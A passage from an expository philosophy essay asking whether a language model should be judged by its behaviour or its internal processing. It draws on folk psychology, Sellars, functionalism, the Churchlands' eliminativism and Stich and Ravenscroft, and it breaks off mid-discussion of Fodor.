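# Internal and external folk psychology: should a language model be judged by its behaviour or by its underlying processing?

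## What is folk psychology, and what does it mean to judge a language model by it?

Folk psychology is the everyday understanding of people in terms of belief, desire, intention and similar states. We use it when we say that Anna caught the early train because she wanted a seat and believed the later one would be full. People now apply it to chatbots too. Suppose an assistant fills in a user's calendar from a long email thread and misses the message that moved a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday. When she sees the calendar, she tells a colleague that the assistant thinks the meeting is on Tuesday.

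From that remark, the colleague can predict that the assistant will answer "Tuesday" if he asks, and that it will offer Thursday as a free day. He can also guess at the cause of the error. But he still doesn't know whether the assistant literally thinks anything. Philosophers were arguing about how such remarks work, and what makes them true of people, decades before chatbots existed, and much of the present dispute draws on that older debate.

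### Propositional attitudes and the story of Jones

The user's remark has a standard form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief writes as "S A that P": a subject, an attitude, and a sentence expressing a proposition. Here the subject is the assistant, the attitude is thinking, and the proposition is that the meeting is on Tuesday. A mental state directed at a proposition is called a propositional attitude. People can take different attitudes to the same proposition, so the user may fear that the meeting is on Tuesday while her colleague hopes it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* compares beliefs to assertions and desires to commands, since a belief is true or false, whereas a desire is satisfied or unsatisfied. Beliefs and desires also produce action together. Someone who thinks the meeting is on Tuesday will turn up on Tuesday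 only if she wants to attend.

A mainstream view in analytic philosophy is that this everyday practice is a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), one attraction of the view is that people don't observe beliefs directly but infer them, as hidden causes, from what others say and do. Another is that words like "belief" seem to get their meaning from their links to other words in a network of principles, much as "electron" does. Simulation theorists think instead that people understand others by using their own minds as a model, without relying on principles about minds. Other critics think that folk psychology serves mainly to justify and regulate conduct, and only secondarily to predict it.

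The theory view seems odd at first, since hardly anyone who says "she thinks it's Tuesday" feels like a theorist. Stich and Ravenscroft (1993), in *What is Folk Psychology?*, trace the view to the explanatory style of cognitive science and to a deliberately fictional story in the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's 1956 essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*. They divide the story into three stages.

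The story begins with imaginary ancestors whose language describes only public objects and their public properties. Sellars calls the language "Rylean", after Gilbert Ryle, who analysed talk about the mind as talk about how people behave and would behave. These ancestors can say what Dick would do if it rained, what his words mean and whether those words are true, but they have no word for a thought.

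Then a genius named Jones appears. He notices that people act intelligently both when they talk their way through a task and when they say nothing. Dick sometimes says "the meeting is on Tuesday" and sets off for the hall, and on other Tuesdays he sets off in silence. (The meeting comes from the chatbot example; Sellars's own example is a hungry person and something edible.) To explain the silent cases, Jones supposes that inner episodes lie behind both what people say and what they do, and he models these episodes on speech. They have meaning and are about things, as speech is, but they involve no sound and no hidden tongue. Sellars compares them to molecules, which are "in" a gas in the sense that physicists posit them to explain the gas's observable behaviour. Jones makes no claim about what the episodes consist of. They may turn out to be events in the brain, but his theory does not depend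 on that.

In the last stage, Jones teaches the theory to everyone else. They apply it to one another and then to themselves, at first by watching their own behaviour. When Dick says "I am thinking that p", Jones applauds if the behavioural evidence supports him and frowns if it does not. With this training, Dick learns to report his thoughts fairly reliably without watching his own behaviour. Sellars says it would be "incorrect" simply to call the concepts theoretical, because although they began as part of a theory, people now also use them to report their thoughts.

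Sellars uses the story to challenge the idea that people cannot be wrong about their own thoughts. Dick has privileged access to his thoughts because he can report them without evidence, but his training can fail and lead him to report a thought he is not having. Stich and Ravenscroft add that Jones's whole theory might be a bad one, in which case every such report is false. Sellars did not stress this possibility, but eliminativism, the view that beliefs and desires do not exist, depends on it.

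Stich and Ravenscroft reply that the story of Jones need not be true to show that people could talk about their minds exactly as they do now and still be mistaken, so their feeling of certainty does not prove that they are right. They take more seriously the objection that Jones taught his theory out loud, whereas parents do not teach their children such a theory and could not state it if asked. A defender of the theory view has to say that people hold the theory tacitly, which makes cognitive science relevant.

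The assistant can also produce the sentence "I believe the meeting is on Tuesday". If a sincere report from Dick does not guarantee that he has the belief, a sincere report from the assistant does not guarantee it either. Jones had also checked Dick's reports against the rest of his conduct, which gave some reason to trust them. Whether there is similar reason to trust an assistant's reports depends on how it came to produce them.

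### How a language model works

A language model is an artificial neural network, a system that learns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. After "the meeting is on", it might give "Tuesday" a high probability and "Thursday" a lower one. The system builds a reply one token at a time by picking a likely token, adding it to the sequence and running the longer sequence through the network again.

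The network consists of layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The activations are the values the units take on while the network processes a particular text. They change from one user's emails to the next, while the weights stay the same.

In pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the network better at predicting real text, often over trillions of words. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026), the resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, until it behaves like an assistant.

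The ranking looks a little like Jones's applause, but raters are meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and they can judge most replies without asking whether "I believe" matches anything else the model does.

Millière and Buckner think that researchers have to study a trained model to answer most questions about what it can do, although they allow that some limits follow from its design and that its training data constrain what it can learn. They use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system built to predict tokens does nothing else, and so cannot think that a meeting is on any day. The inference fails because the later training has other objectives, and because the objective that shaped a system is not a full description of what the system does.

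### Behaviour, processing and the written chain of thought

A language model's behaviour includes its actual outputs, such as the reply "Tuesday" or a calendar entry, and the replies it would give to other prompts. Researchers also treat the probabilities it assigns to possible next words as behaviour. For instance, they test grammar by comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Millière and Buckner class this as a behavioural experiment, although users don't see the probabilities.

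A model's processing consists of the activations it produces between input and output and the computations that turn one layer's activations into the next. Interpretability research studies what this internal activity represents and how it produces the output. It often starts with a probe, a small classifier used to predict some feature from the activations. A probe might recover "Tuesday" from the assistant's activations, but that would show only that the information is present, since a network can carry information it never uses. Researchers therefore also alter the activations to test whether the model uses the information. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner report, erasing the information about singular and plural from a model's activations damaged its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. The corresponding test on the assistant would be to alter whatever encodes the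 day and see whether the calendar entry changes.

A chain of thought is harder to classify because it can look like a view of the model's processing. It is text that many recent models produce before they answer, and it reads like a person working something out: the first email proposes Tuesday, nobody objects, so the meeting is on Tuesday. The model generates this text token by token, exactly as it generates the answer, so it is output and belongs with behaviour, even when the user never sees it. In the Jones story, it corresponds to thinking out loud, and Jones posited thoughts to explain what lies behind such talk.

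Still, a chain of thought is an unusual piece of behaviour, because the text goes back into the network and can affect what follows. Models that write out their steps can solve problems too long for a single pass through the layers. But Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of the steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right, and that models trained on invalid or even nonsensical steps sometimes do better. So a chain of thought may help to cause the answer "Tuesday" without being an accurate account of how the model reached it.

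### Behaviourism and functionalism

Behaviourism, an older family of views in the philosophy of mind, bears on whether to judge a language model by its behaviour or by its processing. The most relevant version, analytical behaviourism, holds that to ascribe a belief is to describe how someone tends to act in various situations, not to report an inner state. On this view, thinking that the meeting is on Tuesday is just a set of tendencies, such as answering "Tuesday" when asked and keeping the afternoon clear. The usual objection is that no belief comes with a fixed set of tendencies. An assistant told to keep the date secret would not answer "Tuesday". To allow for this, the behaviourist has to mention what the assistant wants or intends, which brings back the mental words that the analysis was meant to remove.

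The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* distinguishes this doctrine from the much milder view that any claim about a mind needs behavioural evidence. Hardly anyone objects to that requirement, but the claim that belief consists in behaviour goes further.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role among inputs, outputs and other states, not by what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses the example of pain, which is roughly the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce distress, a desire to be rid of it, and wincing. The belief about Tuesday would be a state that reading the first email tends to cause and that, together with a desire to avoid clashes, tends to produce a warning about Tuesday's dentist appointment. A state in a computer can therefore be a mental state if it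 has the right causes and effects. But a functionalist cannot look only at inputs and outputs, because the role includes relations to other inner states. How much inner structure this requires depends on whether common sense or scientific psychology specifies the role.

### Three questions that look like one

We can now split the question "should folk psychology decide whether the assistant thinks the meeting is on Tuesday?" into three questions. The interpreter is the one who ascribes a mental state, and the target is the person or system they ascribe it to. In the example, the interpreters are the user and her colleague, and the target is the assistant.

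**What does the interpreter's folk psychology consist of?** It may be a mechanism in the colleague's head that produces his predictions (an internal account), or the generalisations about minds that people like him accept, perhaps tidied into a theory (an external account). This question is about the colleague, so a researcher could answer it completely without looking inside the language model.

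Whether folk psychology is true depends partly on what it is. Stich and Ravenscroft point out that on some readings it contains no claims, so it can't be false, just as a skill can't. If it does contain claims, and they are so badly wrong that there are no beliefs, then neither the assistant nor the user thinks the meeting is on Tuesday.

**Which facts about the target make an ascription correct?** Even if folk psychology is a good theory of people, the remark about the assistant could still be wrong. Whether it is correct depends on some fact about the assistant, which might be the pattern in its replies or a particular kind of state in its network.

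The word "internal" is the main source of confusion. An internal account of folk psychology concerns what is inside the interpreter, while a claim about a model's internal processing concerns what is inside the target, and neither implies the other. Someone could hold that the colleague's folk psychology is a mechanism in his brain, and also that the judgements he makes with it about the assistant are right whenever they fit the assistant's behaviour. It is also possible to hold that folk psychology is a body of shared generalisations, one of which is that beliefs are inner causes, so that the network's workings do matter.

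### The behavioural and the processing criterion

The dispute over language models is mostly about which facts concerning the target count, and it has two main answers.

The behavioural criterion is the view that a target's actual and possible outputs, suitably interpreted, settle whether it is intelligent or has beliefs. Possible outputs are included because a single reply of "Tuesday" settles very little. The criterion also counts what the assistant would say if the user rephrased the question or pasted in the message that moved the meeting. The outputs need interpretation because a string of characters is an answer about a meeting only under some reading of it. The behavioural criterion is weaker than analytical behaviourism, since someone can accept it while agreeing that inner states exist and cause the outputs, and without trying to translate "believes" into behavioural terms.

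The processing criterion is the view that the answer depends on both the outputs and the kind of inner process that produces them. The criterion does not require a brain, and a functionalist can hold it, since a causal role among inner states is a fact about processing. Its supporters need to say which processes qualify, and they do not all agree.

Neither criterion is a rule about what to measure. Language models sometimes pass a test and then fail a trivial variation of it, which Millière and Buckner treat as a sign that the success did not reflect real competence. Such failures don't favour the internal criterion, because they are themselves behaviour and so count under the behavioural criterion too. A supporter of the behavioural criterion also has good reason to read interpretability research, because knowing how a network works helps to predict how it would respond to prompts that nobody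 has tried.

The two views differ only over whether all of a model's actual and possible outputs are enough to settle what it thinks. Suppose the user knew every reply that the assistant would give to every question about her week. By the behavioural criterion, she would have all the facts she needs to decide whether it thinks the meeting is on Tuesday, but by the processing criterion she might still have to find out what in the network was producing the replies.

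## Why did the Churchlands reject folk psychology?

Both criteria assume that "belief" names something a system could have. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland doubted that even people have beliefs. Paul Churchland (1981) argued in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* that common-sense psychology is a radically false theory, so defective that a completed neuroscience will replace both its principles and the things it posits. If he is right, the user is wrong to say that the assistant thinks the meeting is on Tuesday, and would be just as wrong to say it of her colleague.

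### Folk psychology as an empirical theory

Churchland argues that folk psychology is a false theory, so he first has to show that it is a theory. People explain and predict one another's conduct with remarkable success, and he holds that nobody can do either without at least rough laws that connect conditions with outcomes. When the colleague predicts that the user will turn up on Tuesday, he relies on a law that says roughly that if someone wants something, believes that a certain act will bring it about and is able to perform that act, she will perform it, unless she has conflicting desires or prefers another way of getting it. Churchland thinks that everyone tacitly knows many such laws.

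He then compares them with the laws of physics. Physicists describe a body by putting a number into a blank, as in "has a mass of *n* kilograms". Propositional attitudes have a blank for a proposition instead, as in "believes that *p*". The laws in both fields depend on relations among the items that fill the blanks:

- If a body has mass *m* and a net force *f* acts on it, it accelerates at *f/m*.
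- If a person believes that *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, then, barring confusion or distraction, she believes that *q*.

The law of belief uses entailment to relate propositions, just as the law of motion uses division to relate numbers. Churchland sees the fact that beliefs are about something as only a structural feature of folk psychology's concepts, with a close parallel in mathematical physics. Some philosophers had thought that this feature set beliefs apart from anything merely physical.

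The theory view also lets him explain how we know that other people have minds. That the user has beliefs is a hypothesis, justified by how well it explains her behaviour. A Martian with a quite different psychology could reach the same hypothesis by watching her. As in the story of Jones, people's certainty about their own beliefs doesn't prove the theory true, since people looking at the night sky were once just as certain that a sphere of stars turned around them.

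Churchland says in the same passage that such hypotheses mostly succeed, and that it is therefore reasonable to believe that other people have beliefs and desires. This is odd given that he goes on to reject folk psychology, but it doesn't contradict that rejection, because a hypothesis can be reasonable to hold while it has no serious rival and still be false.

### Failure, stagnation and isolation

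Churchland's first objection is that there is much people cannot explain in terms of belief and desire. They can't say why they spend a third of their lives asleep, what mental illness is, why some individuals are more intelligent than others, how someone catches a fly ball on the run, how the brain builds a three-dimensional scene from two flat images, or how memory finds the relevant item so fast.

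Defenders of folk psychology can answer much of this list by saying that nobody ever used beliefs to explain depth vision. A theory of chess strategy is no worse for not explaining why players get tired. Churchland half accepts the point, since he says that the failures do not yet show folk psychology to be false, only that it is superficial. Learning is a harder case for its defenders, because folk psychology does claim to explain learning, as acquiring and storing new beliefs. But a baby has to learn how to form and store beliefs in the first place, and that learning cannot itself consist in storing beliefs.

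Churchland's next objection is that folk psychology has shrunk in scope and made little progress. People once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, and meant it literally. Over the last two or three thousand years, they have stopped explaining nearly everything this way except people and the higher animals. Even there, Churchland says, we are hardly better at explaining conduct than Sophocles was. A perfect theory would not need to change, but a theory with this many gaps should have made some progress in twenty-five centuries.

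Psychologists have made progress with the concept of belief in that time. Eric Hochstein, in *When does 'Folk Psychology' Count as Folk Psychological?*, cites the Theory of Planned Behaviour, a model from social psychology that has predicted a range of human behaviours well. Psychologists who use it ascribe beliefs and intentions, but they also take into account social norms, the person's sense of how much control she has, and features of her surroundings. Hochstein concludes that this is no longer folk psychology, just as "time" in modern physics is no longer the everyday notion. Churchland could therefore accept the example and insist that the folk version has not progressed. But that reply would weaken his case, because his target was the category of belief itself, and this research programme has progressed while using it. Hochstein's argument does not require beliefs to map onto brain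 states, and he does not claim that they ever will.

Churchland thinks folk psychology does worst on its fit with other sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience together form one connected account of what human beings are and how they move and perceive. So far, beliefs and desires have no place in it. Scientists sometimes bring an older theory into such an account by reducing it to a newer one, which means showing that both describe the same thing, as when they found that light is electromagnetic waves. Churchland thinks folk psychology's record makes such a reduction unlikely, though not impossible, and that its position resembles that of alchemy when modern chemistry was taking shape.

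Paul Churchland concludes only that a theory with this record is "a serious candidate for outright elimination", a more cautious claim than his reputation suggests. On the most pessimistic reading of the evidence, beliefs would turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

The obvious objection is that folk psychology works. Churchland suspects that much of its success comes from people applying it selectively and forcing their interpretations to fit. He also observes that alchemists could do a good deal with metals because of lore they learned as apprentices, with little help from the four spirits in their theory. The comparison shows that a bad theory can coexist with practical success, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the colleague's prediction. He hears one sentence, "she thinks it's Tuesday", and can say which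 room she will be in at a particular hour next week. If there is no such state as thinking it's Tuesday, the eliminativist has to explain why the sentence was so useful, and in 1981 Churchland had only a sketch of an explanation.

### The functionalist defence and the alchemists

Functionalists can answer the charge of isolation because they define belief by its causal role. We shouldn't expect a state defined this way to correspond to any one kind of brain state, so its failure to reduce to neuroscience is not evidence against it.

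Churchland replies with an analogy to alchemy. The alchemists held that four spirits, which they called mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac, gave substances their properties. The spirit mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. Suppose alchemy had survived until atomic chemistry arrived, and a defender had then claimed that "being ensouled by mercury" was really a functional state. A substance is in that state if it tends to reflect light, liquefy under heat and unite with other matter in the same state, though the exact pattern depends on which of the other three states it is also in. On this view, what a substance is made of doesn't matter, so chemists cannot refute the theory by finding atoms. Alchemists could even claim to have made gold, provided "gold" meant anything with enough of the right surface properties. One could defend the phlogiston theory in the same way.

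The story shows that anyone with a failed theory could make the functionalist's move, so the move is no evidence that the theory is sound. Churchland adds that the defence assumes what it was supposed to prove, namely that beliefs and desires pick out the features that all thinking systems share. He does not object to the idea that thought is a matter of abstract organisation, which an eliminativist can also believe, but he denies that the correct description of that organisation will look much like folk psychology.

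The argument does not refute functionalism about belief, and I doubt that any analogy could. A functionalist who treats the roles as open to test, as Churchland concedes the philosopher Jerry Fodor does, can say that the mercury role turned out to explain little and the belief role explains a lot. The two sides must then compare the theories' explanatory records again. The alchemy story matters more here for Churchland's remark about machines than for its effect on functionalists. He expected people to build real artificial intelligence eventually, but warned that arranging surface properties might be the wrong way to do it, as it had been for making real gold. Engineers might first have to find the underlying kind of process that produces the surface properties.

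### Norms and self-refutation

Some philosophers hold that folk psychology sets out how a rational person ought to think, and deny that it describes how anyone does think. On this view, people's lapses in reasoning do not count against folk psychology, just as their mistakes in arithmetic do not count against arithmetic. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett had defended a similar view.

Churchland points out that the laws of folk psychology refer to logical relations just as the gas law refers to arithmetical ones, and nobody thinks the gas law prescribes how gases should behave. People happen to value many of the patterns these laws describe, but not all of them. According to one law, someone who wants with all her heart that *p* be false, and learns that *p*, will be shattered unless she is unusually strong. He also thinks these laws capture little of the rationality that scientists,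 and even children, show in practice. And language is a late skill, learned by a brain that already thinks in other ways, so there is little reason to assume that good thinking consists in relations among sentence-like states. Norms would survive the end of folk psychology, but people would have to restate them in other terms.

This is a good reply to the claim that logical relations make a theory normative, but it does less to answer a subtler worry that an interpreter can't work out what someone believes without first assuming that most of that person's beliefs make sense. If that is so, the interpreter relies on a norm before testing any law.

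A more popular objection is that the eliminativist refutes himself. His statement means something only if it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate. If he is right, there are no beliefs or intentions, so his statement is meaningless and cannot be true. Churchland answers that this argument relies on a theory in which words get their meaning from beliefs, and an eliminativist will reject that theory along with the beliefs. He borrows a parallel from Patricia Churchland. Someone in the seventeenth century might have said that a person who denies the existence of vital spirit refutes himself, since without vital spirit he would be dead and unable to assert anything. The reply shows that the objection assumes its conclusion, but the eliminativist still needs another account of meaning and assertion, and the 1981 paper does not give one.

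### Patricia Churchland's *Neurophilosophy*

When Patricia Churchland published *Neurophilosophy* in 1986, most philosophers of mind were functionalists who thought the details of the brain mattered to doctors but not to a theory of the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* describes the book as a turning point. It set out the previous decade's arguments for eliminativism, and the philosophy of science behind them, but it also spent five chapters teaching readers basic neuroscience and another 70 pages explaining three theories of brain function that scientists were discussing at the time. Lynn Nadel's review of the book, *A Tour of the Human Mind*, says Churchland's main claim was that a new paradigm for studying the mind was emerging, and describes her as vociferously opposed to folk psychology.

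The book's layout reflects a difference between Patricia's case and Paul's. In 1981 Paul argued mostly from the history of science and treated neuroscience as folk psychology's future successor, whereas Patricia presented the neuroscience to philosophers and expected them to learn it, as she had done herself. In Jones-Dilworth's *Q&A with Dr. Patricia Churchland*, an undated interview, she recalls approaching the head of anatomy at the University of Manitoba because she couldn't tell from flat diagrams how brain areas connected, and then attending anatomy classes with the medical students. She rejects the view, which she associates with Fodor and Dennett, that the mind is a program that could run on anything. She thinks the brain has nothing like a program, and that understanding the difference between feeling sad and feeling happy requires studying how neurons connect, their protein channels,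 and chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine.

Matthew Brown, a philosopher whose dissertation Paul supervised, writes in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, that Patricia concentrated on neurobiology and Paul, from about 1986, on artificial neural networks. Brown adds that they collaborated too often for this division to be strict. In one joint paper, *Intertheoretic Reduction*, the Churchlands argue that psychology might someday reduce to computational neurobiology, and answer five popular objections to the idea. This is compatible with eliminativism, because the psychology that reduces need not be the one people have now. A future science of the mind could reduce to neurobiology precisely because it no longer included beliefs.

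### Knowledge as weights, thought as vectors

In 1981 Paul Churchland speculated about what might replace the concept of belief. He imagined a science that described a person's state as a solid shape in a space of four or five dimensions. A sentence the person sincerely asserted would be like a shadow of that solid, cast onto a single line. It would carry enough information about the person's state to be worth saying, but would leave most of it out. This suggests how "she thinks it's Tuesday" could be useful without being true.

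Neural networks gave him something more definite. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, explain the idea using a network with a layer of input units, a middle or "hidden" layer, and a layer of output units. The activations across a layer form a list of numbers, or vector, and the weights determine how the network turns one layer's vector into the next layer's. The network's knowledge is stored in the weights, and its thinking consists of transforming these vectors.

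A toy network that judges whether berries are good to eat shows how this works. It has two input units, one for redness and one for softness, each running from 0 to 1. Hidden unit A takes the redness and subtracts half the softness. Hidden unit B adds half the redness to the softness. The output, a score for how good the berry is, is half of A plus half of B. (Working networks also put each sum through a further function, which the example leaves out.)

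| Berry | Input (redness, softness) | Hidden layer (A, B) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.7 |
| Green | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.0, 0.5) | 0.25 |

The network gives the red berry a higher score than the green one, and everything it has learned about berries is stored in six weights: 1, −0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. None of these weights stands for "red berries are good to eat". If training lowers the weight from redness to unit A from 1 to 0.5, the red berry's score falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and the green berry's falls from 0.25 to 0.2. Crossing one sentence off a list leaves the others unchanged, but changing this one weight affects the score of every berry that is at all red. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon later based an argument about belief on this feature of networks.

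Brown, explaining Paul's mature view, calls a hidden layer with more units a map. A network that has learned to sort faces by sex represents each face as a point in a space of many dimensions. Typical male faces cluster in one region and typical female faces in another, and ambiguous faces lie near the border between them. On this view, a concept is a dense region of the space. The network may still place a blurred or partly hidden face in the right region, and Paul took this ability, "vector completion", to be the basis of reasoning that goes beyond the evidence.

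The title of Paul Churchland's short paper *Activation vectors versus propositional attitudes* (1992) presents the two as rivals. Vectors are certainly a rival to Fodor's view that thinking is the manipulation of sentence-like items in the head. The berry network contains no sentences, but folk psychology may not require any. Someone could say that the hidden pattern (0.6, 0.8) is how this network registers that a berry is good, and that a far richer pattern in a person is her belief that it is good. Neuroscience would then have found out what beliefs are. To get from vector coding to the elimination of beliefs, the Churchlands must also claim that nothing in the patterns behaves enough like a belief to be called one. Whether that is true depends on what the patterns in brains and large networks turn out to be like.

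### *Could a Machine Think?*

The 1990 article is a reply to the American philosopher John Searle. In his Chinese Room thought experiment, a man answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for symbols he can't read. Searle argued that syntax, the handling of symbols by their shape, is not sufficient for meaning, so manipulating symbols by rules could never amount to understanding.

Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that his room does not understand Chinese, but they deny that he has shown why. They say his premise about syntax is nearly the same as his conclusion, and they illustrate this with a parallel argument. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light is electromagnetic waves. A critic could have answered that forces are not sufficient for luminance, and asked doubters to picture a man waving a magnet in a dark room. By Maxwell's theory he is making electromagnetic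 waves, yet the room stays pitch-black. In fact the man waves the magnet about 10<sup>15</sup> times too slowly for anyone to see the light. People could not have learned what light is from their inability to imagine it in that room, and the Churchlands think the same is true of meaning in Searle's room.

Their own doubts about classical AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for symbols, came from how it performed. Signals travel roughly a million times faster through a computer than through a brain, but programs took far longer than animals do to recognise objects. The more knowledge programmers gave their systems, the more trouble the systems had finding the relevant part in time. Brains avoid these problems by processing millions of signals at once and storing knowledge in the connections between neurons.

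Searle also had a version of his argument for parallel systems, in which each person in a gymnasium plays the part of a neuron. The Churchlands calculate that a fair simulation would need at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. They say that if someone did assemble it, with every pathway copied from a human brain, we should assume by default that it would think. They allow that it might not, because the vector theory of the brain might be wrong.

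A machine passes the Turing test if its typed replies can't be told from a person's. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that passing is not sufficient for conscious intelligence, because "it is important that the right sorts of things be going on inside". They therefore held the processing criterion, but they did not think the right sorts of things had to be biological. Carver Mead's group at the California Institute of Technology had built an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea on chips, and their output closely resembled that of the real organs without any neurochemicals. The Churchlands considered how closely a machine must copy a brain to be a question for research.

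The Churchlands' reasons do not fully support judging a machine by its underlying processing. They reject classical machines because such machines do badly at ordinary cognitive tasks and brain-like ones do well. Someone who judges only by behaviour can agree, since slowness and failure show up in behaviour. The argument does not cover the harder case of a machine that does everything right but has the wrong internal processing. Paul Churchland's remark that fool's gold would still not be gold even if it passed every test at the jeweller's fits that case better. But the remark assumes that intelligence, like gold, has a hidden nature, and the 1990 article leaves that question to future science.

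### Eliminativism and language models

If there are no beliefs, as eliminativism holds, then the assistant doesn't think that the meeting is on Tuesday. But the user has no beliefs either, and she is intelligent, so intelligence does not require beliefs. A critic who says that the assistant merely produces text and believes nothing has therefore not yet found a difference between the assistant and the user. He has to name something else that people have and the model lacks.

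None of this shows that the assistant is intelligent. People might have some other inner organisation, not yet described, that produces the effects folk psychology attributes to belief, and a language model might have nothing of the kind. The argument also doesn't help those who want to ascribe beliefs from behaviour, because the assistant can't have a state that doesn't exist, however perfect its outputs are.

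Churchland also leaves a loophole by describing folk psychology as a theory of how people and the higher animals work. If the theory fails for them, that wouldn't prove that nothing else has beliefs. Programmers could build a machine that stores sentences and derives new ones by rule. It might follow the law about *p* and *q* more faithfully than any person does, and so count as having beliefs even though its makers did not. I don't think anyone would conclude that the machine was the better thinker.

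Patricia Churchland has since discussed language models in the Jones-Dilworth interview, using LaMDA, an early conversational model from Google, as her example. She calls their command of language amazing and says that they far surpass programming strategies. They learn from examples, which makes them more like brains than a programmed computer is, although their learning is vastly simpler. She also thinks brains are very different from artificial networks. A network works a little like the cortex, but a cortex without the older structures beneath it, such as the hypothalamus and the basal ganglia, could not even swat a fly. She does not say whether a language model thinks, but her comparison suggests that she would consider much more than its fluency in deciding.

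Brown makes the fullest recent case for Paul's framework. He admits that today's networks differ from those of the 1980s, and that the transformer, the design behind most language models, is less like a brain than the looping networks Paul favoured. He thinks these differences mostly don't matter for the philosophy, because the models still represent things by patterns of activation across layers of weighted connections. In the Blog of the APA, he argues that many confident denials that language models reason come from a folk-psychological picture of reasoning as an orderly sequence of sentences. If Paul was right, reasoning consists of transforming vectors in a space that maps the subject at hand, and a suitably capable language model does that. However, Paul usually discussed networks that took in images and sounds. A model trained on text gets its map of the world second-hand, through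 a medium that Paul thought represented things poorly, and Brown considers this a good basis for criticising the models.

Brown offers all this tentatively, as a starting point. He writes freely of what language models may "know" and "understand", so he uses the framework to revise those words rather than abolish them. The framework also sets a rather low bar for reasoning. The berry network meets it by transforming vectors in a space that maps its subject, yet hardly anyone would say that six weights can think. Someone who judges a language model by its processing therefore has to say which transformations count as reasoning, and the Churchlands' 1990 description is too general to settle that.

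## What did Stich and Ravenscroft mean by internal and external folk psychology?

Paul Churchland's argument works only if folk psychology can be false. In a 1994 paper in *Cognition*, Stich and Ravenscroft questioned whether it can. They noticed that philosophers used "folk psychology" for several different things, some of which contain no claims. Stich had argued for eliminativism in 1983, so he was partly re-examining his own case.

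### The four claims of eliminativism

Eliminativists are not always clear about what they are claiming, but Stich and Ravenscroft think they usually hold that:

- "Belief", "desire" and similar words are theoretical terms of a common-sense theory of the mind, folk psychology.
- This theory is seriously mistaken, and much of what it implies about the causes of behaviour is false.
- A mature science of the mind will not mention beliefs or desires.
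- Beliefs and desires do not exist.

If eliminativism is right and there are no beliefs or desires, Lincoln cannot have signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or thought signing it would weaken the Confederacy. Jerry Fodor said that eliminativism, if right, might be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species".

The difficult step in the eliminativist's argument is from the claim that folk psychology is false to the claim that beliefs do not exist. Ravenscroft, writing later in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds the premise that the things posited by false theories do not exist, but doubts that the argument succeeds even then. The premise is too strong. Ptolemy's theory of the planets was false, since he thought they went round the Earth, but the planets exist. The eliminativist has to show that people are wrong about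 beliefs in the way that chemists were wrong about phlogiston, which does not exist, and not just in the way that Ptolemy was wrong about the planets.

*Attitude and image, or, what will simulation theory let us eliminate?* finds a similar gap in the Churchlands' position. They argued in detail that propositional attitudes are not fundamental to human cognition, and this was their main support for the much more ambitious claim that science will let us drop the mental from our account of what exists.

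Stich and Ravenscroft leave that step alone and examine the claim at the top of the list.

### Five capacities to explain

To find out what "folk psychology" might name, Stich and Ravenscroft begin with what people can do. They list five capacities:

- **Describing.** People say things like "Anna thinks there is someone knocking at the door", and others usually accept it.
- **Explaining.** Anna is looking through the peephole because she thinks someone is knocking.
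- **Predicting.** Almost everyone, asked what a driver will do as she approaches a red light, says that she will stop.
- **Silently anticipating.** When a baseball umpire throws out the star player, spectators' eyes jump to the hot-tempered manager, because they expect him to storm out of the dugout.
- **Recognising generalisations.** Suppose someone believes that all scorpions are poisonous, and comes to believe that Henry's pet is a scorpion. People agree that she will typically come to believe that Henry's pet is poisonous.

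Predictions are easier to check than descriptions or explanations, and most of them turn out to be right. Silent anticipation less obviously involves belief and desire. A cat, for example, anticipates which way a mouse will run, and Stich and Ravenscroft doubt that the cat says anything to itself as it does so. Only the last capacity openly involves anything like the principles of a theory.

The list is incomplete, and it has no natural boundary. If a single mechanism turned out to produce all these skills, researchers could count whatever it does as folk-psychological. If several mechanisms produce them, researchers can only stipulate where folk psychology ends.

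It is also unclear how often people use the concept of belief when exercising these skills. We could predict that a driver will stop at a red light by reasoning that the driver wants to be safe and believes stopping is safest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Daniel Hutto suspects that people instead rely on the fact that most drivers stop at red lights. If he is right about many such cases, the success of everyday prediction is weaker evidence for beliefs than it seems.

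### The little man and his books

Cognitive scientists usually explain a capacity by supposing that people have stored information about how to exercise it. Stich and Ravenscroft quote at length Fodor's 1968 version, in which a little man in the head keeps a library. When someone intends to tie her shoes, the little man fetches a volume called *Tying One's Shoes* and reads an instruction to take the left end of the lace in the left hand. He presses a button that makes the hand do it, then continues through the instructions until he reaches the word "end".

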